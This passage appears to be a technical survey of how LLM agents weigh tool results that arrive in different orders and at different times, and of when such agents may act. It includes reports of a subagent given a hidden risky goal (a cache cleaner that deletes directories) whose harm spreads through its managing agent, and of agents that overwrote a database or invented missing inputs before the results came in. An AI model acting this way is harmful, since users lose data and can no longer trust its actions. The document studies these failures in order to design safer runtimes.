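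Across nine models, reshuffling changed the final outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons. These figures do not measure the effect of reading order alone, because many runs ended before the decisive finding arrived, and two runs that stop early in different orders have read different evidence. When both runs reached the decisive turn, and so had the same findings, the outcomes differed in 3.6% to 20.6% of cases. The lowest figure comes from a model that almost always answered too soon and contributed only seven cases. The range for the other eight models is 6.2% to 20.6%.

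Feng and colleagues report no repeated runs with the order unchanged, so even the smaller range of 6.2% to 20.6% lacks a baseline. Their nearest control kept the findings in order but reassigned the letters of the ten diagnoses, which changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. Because this control includes runs that stopped early, it should be compared with the wider range of 29.0% to 52.9%. Reshuffling the evidence therefore seems to change outcomes more often than reassigning letters does. But we can't tell how much of the smaller range comes from order and how much would appear if the same case were run twice unchanged.

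Feng and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the ten diagnoses at the decisive turn under the two orders. The distributions were very close, with an average divergence of 0.009 to 0.044 for the nine models on a scale where complete disagreement is about 0.69. Each model had reached much the same view of the patient under both orders but acted differently on it. The order of the earlier findings may have affected the models' willingness to answer, but chance variation is also a serious possibility, because a random choice between answering and waiting would produce similar results.

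The effect of reading order is still smaller for scientific evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene. Each prompt held ten experimental results, one that strongly supported the hypothesis and nine that were neutral. For each of 768 hypotheses, the researchers put the strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth and kept the rest in the same order.

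The researchers measured the change in decibans, a logarithmic unit of evidence in which 1 deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. A smaller version of Qwen3 than the one in the tree-planting task, run without reasoning, gave the strong result 0.69 decibans more weight when it came first. That would move a probability of 50% to 54%. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, came from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had retrained as a classifier, and it would move 50% to about 56%. Claude Opus 5 gave the strong result 0.27 decibans less weight when it came first. The researchers detected no effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

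GPT-5.6 Sol is the same model that went from 0% to 83% in the cloud-backup task. Differences between the tasks could explain much of the gap. Nothing in the biology prompts contradicted the strong result, whereas the reports in the cloud-backup task supported different options and the model had to name one. A small change in the weight given to evidence can reverse a choice between close options, but it barely moves a stated probability. Igoe and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, and the two designs differ in so many other ways that none of these explanations is certain.

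### When order should make no difference

For an ideal reasoner, the order of a fixed set of evidence is irrelevant. Suppose the agent has to judge whether the supplier is risky or sound, and starts with even odds. The court record is four times as likely to look as it does if the supplier is risky. The profile is four times as likely to look as it does if the supplier is sound. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of "risky" by a ratio for each piece of evidence:

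$$1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 = 1 \times 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$$

The odds end up even in both orders, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

Each report keeps the same ratio wherever it comes in the reading order only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the supplier's true condition is given, one report carries no further information about what another will contain. A news story that merely repeats the court filing is not independent of it, so whichever of the two is read second adds little. A Bayesian who allows for the overlap reaches the same total in either order, but attributes the shared evidence to whichever report came first.

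Language models seem to depart from this rule in a specific way. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model that already leans toward some answers receives a message proposing one, such as a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15. (The correct answer is 127.) They describe the result with a law that, on the scale of log-odds, comes to

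$$L_{\text{after}} = w\,L_{\text{before}} + E$$

where $L$ is the model's leaning toward an answer, $E$ is the push from the message and $w$ is the weight that the model keeps on its earlier leaning. A Bayesian has $w = 1$. Over more than ten million trials with twelve models, every measured weight was below one. On arithmetic problems it lay between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave up a large part of what they had believed before the message came.

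If the model applies the same discount at every message, order starts to matter. Two messages with pushes $E_1$ and $E_2$, read in that order, give

$$L_{12} = w(wL_0 + E_1) + E_2 = w^2L_0 + wE_1 + E_2$$

The later message counts in full and the earlier one counts only $w$ times. Reading them the other way round gives $w^2L_0 + wE_2 + E_1$, and the difference between the two is

$$L_{12} - L_{21} = (1-w)(E_2 - E_1)$$

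The effect of reading order is zero for a Bayesian, or when both messages support the same conclusion equally strongly. Otherwise, the result leans toward the message read last.

With $w = 0.5$, which is within the measured range, the two documents in the supplier example no longer cancel out. When the profile comes first, it lowers the odds of "risky" to 1/4. The model then halves the log-odds, which raises the odds to 1/2, and the court record multiplies them by 4. The final odds are 2, or a 67% chance that the supplier is risky. When the court record comes first, the odds rise to 4, fall to 2 when the model halves the log-odds, and end at 1/2 after the profile, which is a 33% chance and reverses the verdict. In a chain of four results, the weights would be 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so a slow court record that arrived last would count eight times as much as a cached profile that arrived first.

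Kawada and Kellis report that sequences of messages produced the order effects their law implies. But those messages proposed answers, while a court record supplies facts from which the model has to draw its own conclusion. The calculation also assumes that the model discounts its current view again at every step. An agent that writes down a verdict after each result seems closer to this assumption than one that reads everything in a single prompt. If a model instead discounted its starting view once and then weighed all the evidence together, a result's position would not affect its weight. If a model gave too much weight to its earlier verdict, $w$ would be above one and the same formula would favour the first result.

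### Why the direction varies

The evidence does not support a general rule that the first result wins, or that the last one does.

| Model and task | Which position gained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, tree planting | Last, for the equity report | Moafi and Vashagh |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tree planting | No simple rule; the heat and cost reports mattered most | Moafi and Vashagh |
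| Smaller Qwen3 without reasoning, biology | First, slightly | Igoe and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | Neither | Igoe and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5, biology | Later, slightly | Igoe and colleagues |
| Models weighing successive proposed answers | Later | Kawada and Kellis |
| Nine of ten search agents, results page | First | *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* |

The direction of the bias depends on the combination of model and task. Kawada and Kellis found the same for the weight $w$. Most of its variation came from particular pairings of model and subject, and model size did not determine it. A developer therefore can't look up a model's bias in a table like this one and apply it to a supplier check. Three causes probably contribute, and they can counteract one another.

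*Causal attention.* These models process text from left to right, and the representation of each word can draw only on the words before it. Early text therefore feeds into the processing of everything that follows. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, put a number on this advantage by adding up the attention that each position receives. Suppose there are four positions, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the positions before it. The first then receives all of its own attention, half of the second's, a third of the third's and a quarter of the fourth's:

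$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 2.08$$

By the same sum, the second position receives 1.08, the third 0.58 and the fourth 0.25.

Wu and colleagues derive from this a theorem that primacy is unavoidable in such models, but the result is weaker than the word "primacy" suggests. Their definition counts any difference between the answer to a sequence and the answer to its reverse, whichever end benefits, so a model that always followed the last report would satisfy it. The proof also assumes that the output depends on position as well as content, which is already most of the conclusion. The theorem establishes that some reordering of at least one input changes the output, but not the size or direction of the effect.

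Real models don't spread their attention evenly either. For their numerical predictions, Wu and colleagues assume that attention fades with distance, which gives recent text more weight. They tested the predictions on twelve models from the GPT-4 generation. Each test planted an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences before an estimation question, and the number pulled the estimate more strongly the earlier it appeared. This may not hold for newer models, or for tool results that bear on the decision.

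A second theorem concerns how many runs it takes to remove the bias by averaging. To cancel every order effect exactly, a developer would have to run the model on every possible order, which takes 24 runs for four reports and more than 3.6 million for ten. A random sample of orders needs far fewer runs, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, to at most about 5 percentage points after a hundred. The theorem does not rule out other methods, such as always presenting the reports in the same order, which makes the input independent of arrival order but does not make the model neutral.

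The best evidence that training changes the effect of reading order comes from Igoe and colleagues, who trained one Qwen3 model in several ways on the same forecasting task. Before training, and without reasoning, evidence in the first position had an advantage of 0.69 decibans. Training the model to state a probability reduced this to 0.18, while the advantage was 1.01 after training it as a classifier. In a version trained to reason before giving its probability, later positions had the advantage, by 0.27 decibans. All these versions read from left to right, so that alone can't explain why the advantage moved to later positions.

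Reasoning before the answer lowered the advantage of the first position by about half a deciban in both the original model and the trained one, though the result for the original model is barely distinguishable from chance. The order preferences may also come from patterns in ordinary text. News reports tend to put the main point first, while in a conversation a later correction replaces an earlier statement, and a model could learn either pattern. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

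An agent that records a provisional verdict after every result reads its own earlier verdicts along with the evidence. In the experiments of Moafi and Vashagh, most models changed their provisional choice about once per run, and Qwen3 did so about twice. The changes came most often after the second report, and the final decision rarely differed from the last provisional one. Recording verdicts could produce primacy, if the model resists changing an early verdict, or recency, if it abandons one too readily when new evidence arrives.

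Reading order can affect a decision even without provisional verdicts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the cloud-backup reports in a single prompt and gave no provisional verdicts, changing their order raised its choice of the target from 0 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. The increase was smaller, from 47% to 93%, when it read the reports one per turn.

### Why rearranging search passages achieves little

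Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found almost no gain from putting good evidence in the positions a model attends to most. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages and places them in the prompt before the model answers. They used factual questions with short answers, taken from three public collections.

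The first tests used an artificial set-up in which one passage contained the answer and the surrounding passages were unlikely to mislead. As the useful passage moved through five positions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a small model from Alibaba, varied between 79.0% and 82.7%, and was highest when the passage came first or last. The models did prefer certain positions, but in these controlled tests this never shifted accuracy by more than about 5 points.

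Positions in the prompt that make a useful passage more influential also make a harmful one more influential. A strongly distracting passage looks relevant but lacks the answer, and it can lead the model to answer anyway. With the useful passage first, accuracy was 80.8% when the other passages were harmless. It fell to 75.1% when a strong distractor was in the middle and to 72.9% when the distractor was last.

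Cuconasu and colleagues then arranged the five highest-ranked passages from real search systems in several orders, including the search ranking, its reverse, and two that used the positions that had worked best in the controlled tests. For Qwen 2.5, with the strongest search system, accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 71.7%. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, it ranged from 74.3% to 75.5%. No order produced accuracy significantly different from that of a random shuffle.

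Their explanation is that search systems rank both useful and distracting passages high because both resemble the question. With the better search systems, more than 60% of questions had at least one strong distractor among the top ten passages. Moving the top passages into favoured positions therefore promotes both the answer and the distractors, and the effects roughly cancel.

This is solid evidence against elaborate reordering schemes for factual search. It doesn't contradict the tree-planting result, because accuracy is an average over many questions, so changes in individual answers can cancel out. If a new order corrects eight answers in a hundred and spoils eight others, accuracy stays the same although 16 answers have changed. Moafi and Vashagh repeated a single decision, so changes in other answers couldn't cancel out a change in that one.

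The evidence also differs in kind. One passage often contains the answer to a factual question, and a model that finds it can ignore the rest. In the tree-planting task, every report is relevant, and the model has to decide how much equity should count against cost. No single passage settles that, so a report's position has more room to influence the decision. The models in the retrieval study are also older and mostly small, so a developer can't use their scores to predict how a current model would handle conflicting reports.

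A supplier check involves both looking up facts and making judgements. One record shows whether the company is registered, so the order of the other results should hardly affect that answer. Deciding whether a clean profile outweighs two old lawsuits takes judgement, much like weighing equity against cost. The search engine in the retrieval study also placed useful and harmful passages differently for each question, but response times put the court record last for nearly every supplier. Any bias the model has towards earlier or later results would therefore not average out across suppliers.

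## Deciding whether the agent may act before every result is in

Sorting can't supply a result that hasn't arrived, such as the court record two seconds into the supplier check. Suppose six documents are due and the agent decides after two. There are 30 possibilities for which two arrive first and in what order. Sorting reduces these to 15 pairs, but a model given A and B still has different evidence from one given C and D.

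Waiting for every result removes this difference, but it can take a long time. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, *SPORK* found a median tool delay of 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% of calls took 70 seconds or more. If a runtime sent four such calls together and their delays were independent, it would wait at least 70 seconds in nearly one in five turns.

### The same six documents and a wasted search

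Ren and colleagues recorded two runs on a question that compares the death dates of film directors. In both runs, the agent received the same six documents and searched only once, after the second document arrived. The documents included a film page that named K. Subash, one of the directors, but no biography of him.

In one run, the agent had Subash's name before it searched, so it looked him up, found the biography with his date of death, and answered correctly. In the other run, it did not yet have the name and used its search to find out who the director was. The film page then arrived with the name, but the agent had no search left to look up the date and did not reach the correct answer.

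### How much timing changes the search

To measure this effect, Ren and colleagues used questions from three public collections, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, that each require several documents to answer. For each question, they left one necessary document out of the six-document packet but kept it in a searchable archive. They filled the packet's remaining places with related but unhelpful pages. The search engine always returned the same five documents for the same query, so any change in what the agent retrieved had to come from whether it searched or which query it chose.

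The experiment ran each question twice in each of eight delivery orders. The agent chose whether to search or answer either after two results had arrived or after all six had. DeepSeek V4 Flash handled 600 questions without reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Luna handled 400 with low reasoning effort.

The researchers compared the documents that two runs retrieved and calculated the share that only one run had found. They then subtracted *same-order variation*, the disagreement between runs with the same order. When the agent decided after two results had arrived, changing the order added 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points of disagreement across the eight combinations of model and question type. Most of this added disagreement disappeared when the agent waited. For GPT-5.6 Luna on HotpotQA, it fell from 12.7 points to 3.3.

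Having the model read the two early documents together in a fixed order, instead of taking notes on each as it arrived, barely helped. On 2Wiki questions that follow a single chain of facts, DeepSeek's excess disagreement was 21.7 points with the fixed order and 21.6 with the notes. GPT-5.6 Luna's was 12.5 points with the fixed order and 12.7 with the notes on HotpotQA, and 11.2 and 11.7 on MuSiQue.

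The final answers varied less than the searches. With DeepSeek, changing the order increased disagreement between answers by 12.1 points on the chain questions, but by only 2.5 on 2Wiki questions that compare two things, as the film question does. Runs in the same order already gave different answers to those comparison questions about a third of the time. A comparison also often has only two plausible answers, so two agents can agree even if they found different evidence.

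The differences lasted after the slow documents came in. The researchers let the agent run its early search, delivered the other four documents, and asked the agent what it would do next. Every run now had the same six original documents, but the proposed searches still led to different sets of documents. These sets differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more between runs with different arrival orders than between runs with the same order.

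Some of this lasting difference is reasonable. On the chain questions, DeepSeek's runs differed mainly in whether they searched again, and an agent that has already found the missing biography has no reason to search again. On MuSiQue, they differed more in what they searched for. So an agent's early search can affect its later ones even when it receives the late results in full.

### Whether waiting improves the answers

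Waiting changed accuracy a lot on some questions and hardly at all on others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the agent took notes on each document and could search once. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Questions | DeepSeek, after two arrivals | DeepSeek, after all six | Change, DeepSeek | Change, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki, comparisons | 59.5 | 89.8 | +30.3 | +36.1 |
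| 2Wiki, chains | 21.5 | 38.8 | +17.4 | +18.2 |
| HotpotQA | 34.5 | 38.1 | +3.6 | +2.1 |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 26.1 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

The changes on HotpotQA and MuSiQue are too small to distinguish from zero. On the comparison questions, the gain came from better-targeted searches. When DeepSeek decided early, it searched in 94% of runs, but only 14% of those searches found the missing document. When it waited, it searched in 84% of runs, and 95% of those searches found it.

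When DeepSeek waited and then read its documents in a single batch without taking notes, its accuracy fell by 2.5 to 8.9 points across the four sets of questions, although the smallest drop could be chance. With all six comparison documents available, it almost never searched and got 66.4% right, against 89.8% when it waited and took notes. It seems to have treated the six documents as all the information it needed. A developer who makes an agent wait should check that it still searches for missing information.

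Early mistakes were also unusually harmful in this experiment, because every question required a search and the agent had only one. Ren and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 chain questions, letting the agent search again after all six documents had arrived. Under these conditions, acting early gave slightly higher accuracy than waiting, 43.6% against 40.9%. The early agent also made more searches, an average of 1.54 per run against 1.13, which may explain its advantage.

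Evidence gathered by acting early was still less reproducible. Changing the delivery order added 10.4 points of disagreement between the documents agents found when they acted early, but only 2.4 points when they waited. For a trivia question, the extra accuracy may matter more than reproducibility. For the supplier check, a company may have to explain why it rejected a bidder, which would be awkward if a second run relied on different documents because a server had been slow.

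Reproducible evidence can still be wrong, however. An agent may search for the wrong director on every run, for example. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied how early choices direct an agent's later tool calls. They found that the internal states of Llama 3.1, an older model, could show that repeated runs had settled into the same behaviour, but not that the behaviour was correct. A prompt that encouraged commitment reduced variation by 28% compared with filler text of the same length, but did not improve accuracy.

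### Reports from subagents, one at a time or together

Search agents only collect documents, but *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that also write files, repair software and complete office tasks. A main agent hands parts of each task to subagents and keeps working while they run. In one condition it receives their results one at a time, and in the other it receives them all together after every subagent has stopped.

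Nine agents attempted 200 tasks three times in each condition. Their average success rate was 29.7% with batched delivery and 26.0% with single delivery. All nine did worse with single delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. If delivery made no difference, all nine would do worse in only about one such experiment in 512. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 42.3% to 38.2%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest drop, from 35.7% to 34.7%. Single delivery also used more tokens for eight of the nine agents.

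The direction of the difference is clearer than its cause. The subagents ran separately in the two conditions, so their reports could differ. Delivering results one at a time also gave the main agent more chances to stop or change course. The researchers designed the tasks around results that could affect work already under way. They held each result until that work would normally exist or a maximum wait had passed. A deployed agent may get such results less often, so the 3.7-point gap is a poor estimate of what it would lose.

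Individual runs do show what can go wrong when an agent acts early. In one task, the agent had to recover a database from an encrypted log of recent changes. With batched delivery, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 decoded the log and rebuilt the records. With single delivery, both opened the database before any subagent had reported, without backing up or decoding the log, and filled in the records from assumptions. Their output had all 11 record numbers but gave one value as 100 instead of 150. The subagents' reports did not contain the full answer in either condition, so the agents failed because they acted before looking at the original evidence.

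In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held half of the required plans. The run ended and the runtime cancelled the subagent before it could deliver them.

An agent that receives a late result also has to decide how to respond, and sometimes it should do nothing. In one task, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement for $42, and the agent should keep the agreement. Zeng and colleagues scored these responses from 0 to 100, with half the score for the process and half for the outcome. The process score depends on making the necessary changes, preserving valid work, avoiding forbidden changes and checking the result. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1. The tasks were solvable, since programs the researchers wrote with knowledge of the requirements scored above 96.

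Telling the agent to replan after every result helped only a little. Across the three agents tested, it raised the response score by 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. A higher response score doesn't show that the agents completed more tasks. The researchers did not report how often the agents followed the instruction, so replanning itself may help more than the instruction did.

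Agents can also go wrong by guessing what a pending result will contain. In *AsyncTool*, weaker models often continued with a task before receiving the result it depended on, and sometimes invented the missing inputs. In one comparison, all twelve models scored lower when the random delay rose from at most one turn to between one and two turns, with GPT-4.1's score falling from 34.6% to 29.5%. These models are mostly from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may guess less often.

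### Corrections before and after the first action

Acting early would do little harm if an agent reliably corrected its early mistakes once late results arrived. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed, and the outcome seems to depend on what the agent has done before those results arrive.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that manage four subagents. One subagent has a hidden risky goal, such as running a cache cleaner that deletes every cache directory, and the other three serve the user. Among tasks in which all four subagents had replied and some of the evidence contradicted a subagent's advice, the risk still spread in 13.4% of those where the managing agent corrected course before its first action and 56.5% of those where it did so afterward.

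The 43-point difference does not measure how much harm a developer would prevent by making an agent wait, because the researchers observed when each correction happened and did not assign its timing. Weaker agents or harder tasks may have produced both late corrections and more harm. Part of the gap may also be built into the comparison, because a harmful first action would already have spread the risk before any correction.

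A more direct finding concerns the damage itself. Once an agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Mao and colleagues also tried forcing a check before each change, using the model Minimax-M3 in three different runtimes. Final harm, on a scale from 0 to 100, hardly changed, going from 17.6 to 17.3 in one runtime, from 16.7 to 17.7 in another and from 20.6 to 21.6 in the third. This was a weak test of timing, because most runs already completed a check before acting, and the rule raised that share by less than nine percentage points. In one runtime, the rule also increased the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. A forced check seems to achieve little unless it brings in evidence the agent would otherwise lack.

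Recovery was much better in an experiment where a mistake changed nothing outside the conversation. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, up to eight steps to search, look things up and answer a question from HotpotQA. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, up to 100.

| Evidence the agent received | F1 score |
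|---|---|
| Correct results throughout | 44.8 |
| A misleading first result, then correct ones | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Misleading but plausible results throughout | 9.5 |
| Unrelated passages throughout | 4.7 |

When the agent could keep searching after a misleading first result, it still gained about three quarters of the benefit that correct evidence gives over no evidence. In another test of the same model, however, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the damage caused by corrupting all of them. GPT-4o was much less vulnerable to a single bad result. Later evidence can repair an early mistake, but developers can't count on this for every model and every kind of error.

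Cautious wording also doesn't mean that the agent will correct itself. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B often expressed more doubt when its evidence was bad but followed that evidence anyway. An agent that calls its approval of the supplier "provisional" may still act on it.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate why one group of agents recovered and the other did not. One obvious difference is that the question-answering agent only had to change its answer, whereas the agents that Mao and colleagues tested could delete files, which they could not restore by changing their conclusions later.

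### Which actions can go ahead

A simple calculation turns this difference into a rule. Let $p$ be the chance that a missing result would change the action. Let $H$ be the cost of having acted wrongly, including the cost of undoing the action and any harm that remains afterwards. Let $W$ be the cost of waiting. Acting early is the better choice on average when

$$pH < W$$

Suppose the court record would change the decision for 5% of suppliers. Searching early for the directors' names might waste two cents if the search turns out to be wrong, so the expected loss is a tenth of a cent. Paying a nonrefundable $20,000 deposit early has an expected loss of $1,000. Both actions would save the same seven seconds. The 5% estimate may be far off, but $H$ is a million times larger for the deposit, so a tenfold error in $p$ would hardly matter.

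The agent can therefore take reversible actions early, but it should hold irreversible ones until every result that could change them has arrived. This rule depends on classifying actions correctly. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for checking what agents do, calls an action reversible if the runtime can restore the previous state on its own, such as by rolling back a database change. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime does not control.

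Some actions fall between these two. *Atomix* (2026), a system for managing agents' tool calls, runs reversible actions immediately and undoes them if the plan fails. Until the agent commits to its plan, it delays the effects of other actions, such as writing a local file, and holds back emails and money transfers. *LEAP* (2026), a method for speeding up agents, runs proposed actions in a copy of the environment and adopts the changes only after the main model chooses the same actions.

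The runtime has to prepare for an undo before it acts. *CoAgent* (2026) coordinates several agents working at once and gives the example of a deleted database, which can't be restored unless the tool saved a copy first. The system requires each tool to save what a reversal would need before running. It blocks tools whose actions can't be reversed, such as external mail and payments, until the agents ahead in its fixed order have finished.

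Cancelling an action may not undo its consequences. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes invitations that still name a meeting room after the agent has given up the booking. In the supplier check, an agent could add the company to an approved list and remove it seven seconds later, but another department's software might have placed an order in between. The reversal can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a reversal is a separate operation that needs its own permissions.

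Searches are reversible in that they leave the outside world unchanged, but an agent with a limited number of them can't get one back. In the film example, $H$ was the whole answer because the agent had only one search. An early search also leaves its results in the context, where they can influence later steps. If reproducibility matters, the runtime can make the final decision in a new prompt that leaves out the agent's early drafts and provisional verdicts, though which documents the agent found may still depend on timing.

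For the supplier check, the rule might work out like this when three results are in and the court record is still missing:

| Proposed action | Go ahead? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the directors named in the registry | Yes | Enough searches remain to follow up on the court record |
| Draft an assessment | Yes | Nobody receives it, and the agent reconsiders it with all four results |
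| Add the supplier to the approved list | Only as a hidden draft | Other software can't see the entry before the court record arrives |
| Email the supplier a decision | No | Wait for the court record |
| Pay a deposit | No | Wait for the court record |

The runtime should enforce the last two rows, since a model may ignore an instruction to wait. *MemTX* (2026), a system for managing agents' memory, shows one way to do this. It marks a belief as tentative until the agent commits it, and it blocks irreversible calls while relevant beliefs are tentative. A refund, for instance, can't go out until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible. For the supplier check, the runtime would also have to stop the agent from committing its verdict before the court record arrives. Otherwise, the agent could commit a verdict based on three results, which would unblock irreversible calls too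 early.

An agent can wait for every result that could change an action without waiting for all the others. Confluent Evidence Acquisition, a method from Ren and colleagues, lets each part of a task start once its own documents are in. For example, the agent could send a deposit that depends on the court record as soon as that record arrives, while a slow search for the supplier's logo is still running.

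For a voice agent, speech can be an irreversible action. If the agent tells a caller that the company approved the supplier, the caller may hang up before a correction comes seven seconds later. While the court search runs, the agent can safely confirm the supplier's registered address and tell the caller that the decision is still pending.

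## Handling cached answers, fast sources and missed deadlines

The company profile reaches the supplier agent in 20 milliseconds because it comes from a *cache*, a store of earlier results that software can reuse instead of doing the same work again. A cached result doesn't include changes made since it was stored, so the first result to arrive can have the oldest content.

### How a cache chooses what to reuse

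An *exact-match cache* reuses a result only if the new request is identical to an earlier one. A search for "judgments against Acme Ltd" would not find the stored answer to "Acme Ltd court judgments". A *semantic cache* also accepts similar requests. It converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with the stored ones, and reuses an old result if the similarity score passes a threshold. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), for example, uses a threshold of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match.

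Both kinds of cache can return an outdated answer, and a semantic cache can also return the answer to a different question. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, collected 20 pairs of similar questions about different things, such as the prices of the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro. A cache that relied on similarity alone would have treated all 20 pairs as matches. A second check, which compared the names in each pair of questions, blocked 15. Companies in the same group often have nearly identical names, so a search on Acme Ltd could return the stored record of Acme Holdings Ltd.

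An imperfect match in the cache doesn't always spoil the answer. *KGCache* (2026) tested a semantic cache for facts that a model needs to answer questions. On one of its two question sets, the cached facts partly differed from what a new search would have found, however strict the threshold for a match. With strict thresholds, the answers still scored within 1.2 percentage points of those produced without a cache.

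### How quickly stored information goes out of date

Mansoor and colleagues also measured how fast web pages change. They fetched the pages behind about 8,000 questions, then fetched them again after roughly 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days. From the changes they estimated a half-life for each kind of information, meaning the time by which half the pages would have changed. If a page has half-life $h$ and the cache stored it a time $\Delta t$ ago, the chance that it has since changed is

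$$P = 1 - 2^{-\Delta t/h}$$

| Kind of information | Half-life | Chance of a change after 1 day | Chance of a change after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 3% | 20% |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 4% | 26% |
| Financial and news facts | 15 hours | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The researchers counted any edit to a page's main text as a change, so even pages about history change within weeks. A small language model reviewed 396 changes and judged that only 34.3% affected the answer. If that share also holds for company facts, a week-old profile has about a 9% chance of leading to a different answer.

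In a simulation with day-old entries, a semantic cache with fixed expiry times saved 72% of searches, but 14.9% of its hits returned content that had since changed. A cache that used the half-lives to estimate this risk saved 98% of searches and returned changed content in 3.3% of hits. A stored answer took 5 milliseconds, while a live search, including loading pages and writing a new answer, routinely took more than 3 seconds.

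A cache can also change which source comes first. Suppose the agent searches the court records in March and finds nothing, and a court rules against the supplier in May. A search in June could return the stored "no judgments found" within milliseconds, so a wrong answer from the court records would be among the first results to arrive instead of the last.

### Whether agents notice that information is old

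In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents recheck information that may be out of date, as a person would recheck yesterday's share price. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already retrieved some information and the user then asked a question that depended on it. The settings ranged from archives to stock markets, and each conversation had three versions with different lengths of time before the last question.

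At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed. They scored each model by averaging how often it called a tool when people wanted a call and how often it refrained when they did not. Random guessing would score 50%.

Without timestamps, nothing in the conversation showed how much time had passed, and the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. The timestamps led most models to call tools more often, both when people wanted them to and when they didn't, so the models got little better at judging when to check.

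The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Without timestamps, the OpenAI and Qwen models mostly relied on the old information, while two small models called a tool almost every time. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the others. Training on the human judgements produced large gains in small open models. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

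Dates seem more useful when a model already has two conflicting results. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models a series of readings and a written summary that supported opposite predictions, only one of which was right. In the recency test, both sources had timestamps and the newer one was always right. In the reliability test, both sources covered the same period, but one was visibly flawed. Either a note warned that the observations behind the summary were incomplete or corrupted, or half the readings were missing.

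The models followed recency more consistently than reliability, which suggests that developers shouldn't expect a label such as "low reliability" to be enough by itself. This doesn't prove that a date always works better than a warning, because the data were synthetic and a series with gaps is a different kind of cue from a written date.

The models did worst when a tool's forecast contradicted the readings it was supposedly based on. When the forecast came after the readings, Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero, although the readings alone were enough to answer correctly. Llama and Mistral followed the forecast much less. A cached profile can mislead a model in the same way if it includes a "low risk" score calculated before the lawsuits.

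The two studies' findings are compatible because the tasks differed. Carletti and colleagues supplied the newer evidence, so the models only had to choose it. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models would detect that their only evidence was old and search for more, which the models did poorly. A timestamp can therefore help an agent choose between two results, but developers shouldn't rely on it to trigger a new search.

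An agent may notice a conflict between sources without changing its decision. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations where documents, some of them misleading, accumulated over four turns. When a prompt allowed the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, to express uncertainty, it acknowledged contradictions in 92% of responses, up from 43%, but its rate of dangerous recommendations fell only from 94% to 87%. A prompt to give more weight to recent sources lowered the rate from 94% to 89%, and the model still deferred to recently retrieved documents that falsely claimed authority. The danger rates are upper limits because the automated scoring overestimated danger. In a smaller sample scored by people, models also often acknowledged a conflict and gave dangerous advice anyway.

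### Whether agents prefer fast tools

An agent could also favour fast sources by calling them more often. Before a tool runs, the model usually has only its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested how each of these affects the choice. Five models chose between tools that did the same job, such as sending an email, and differed in one respect at a time.

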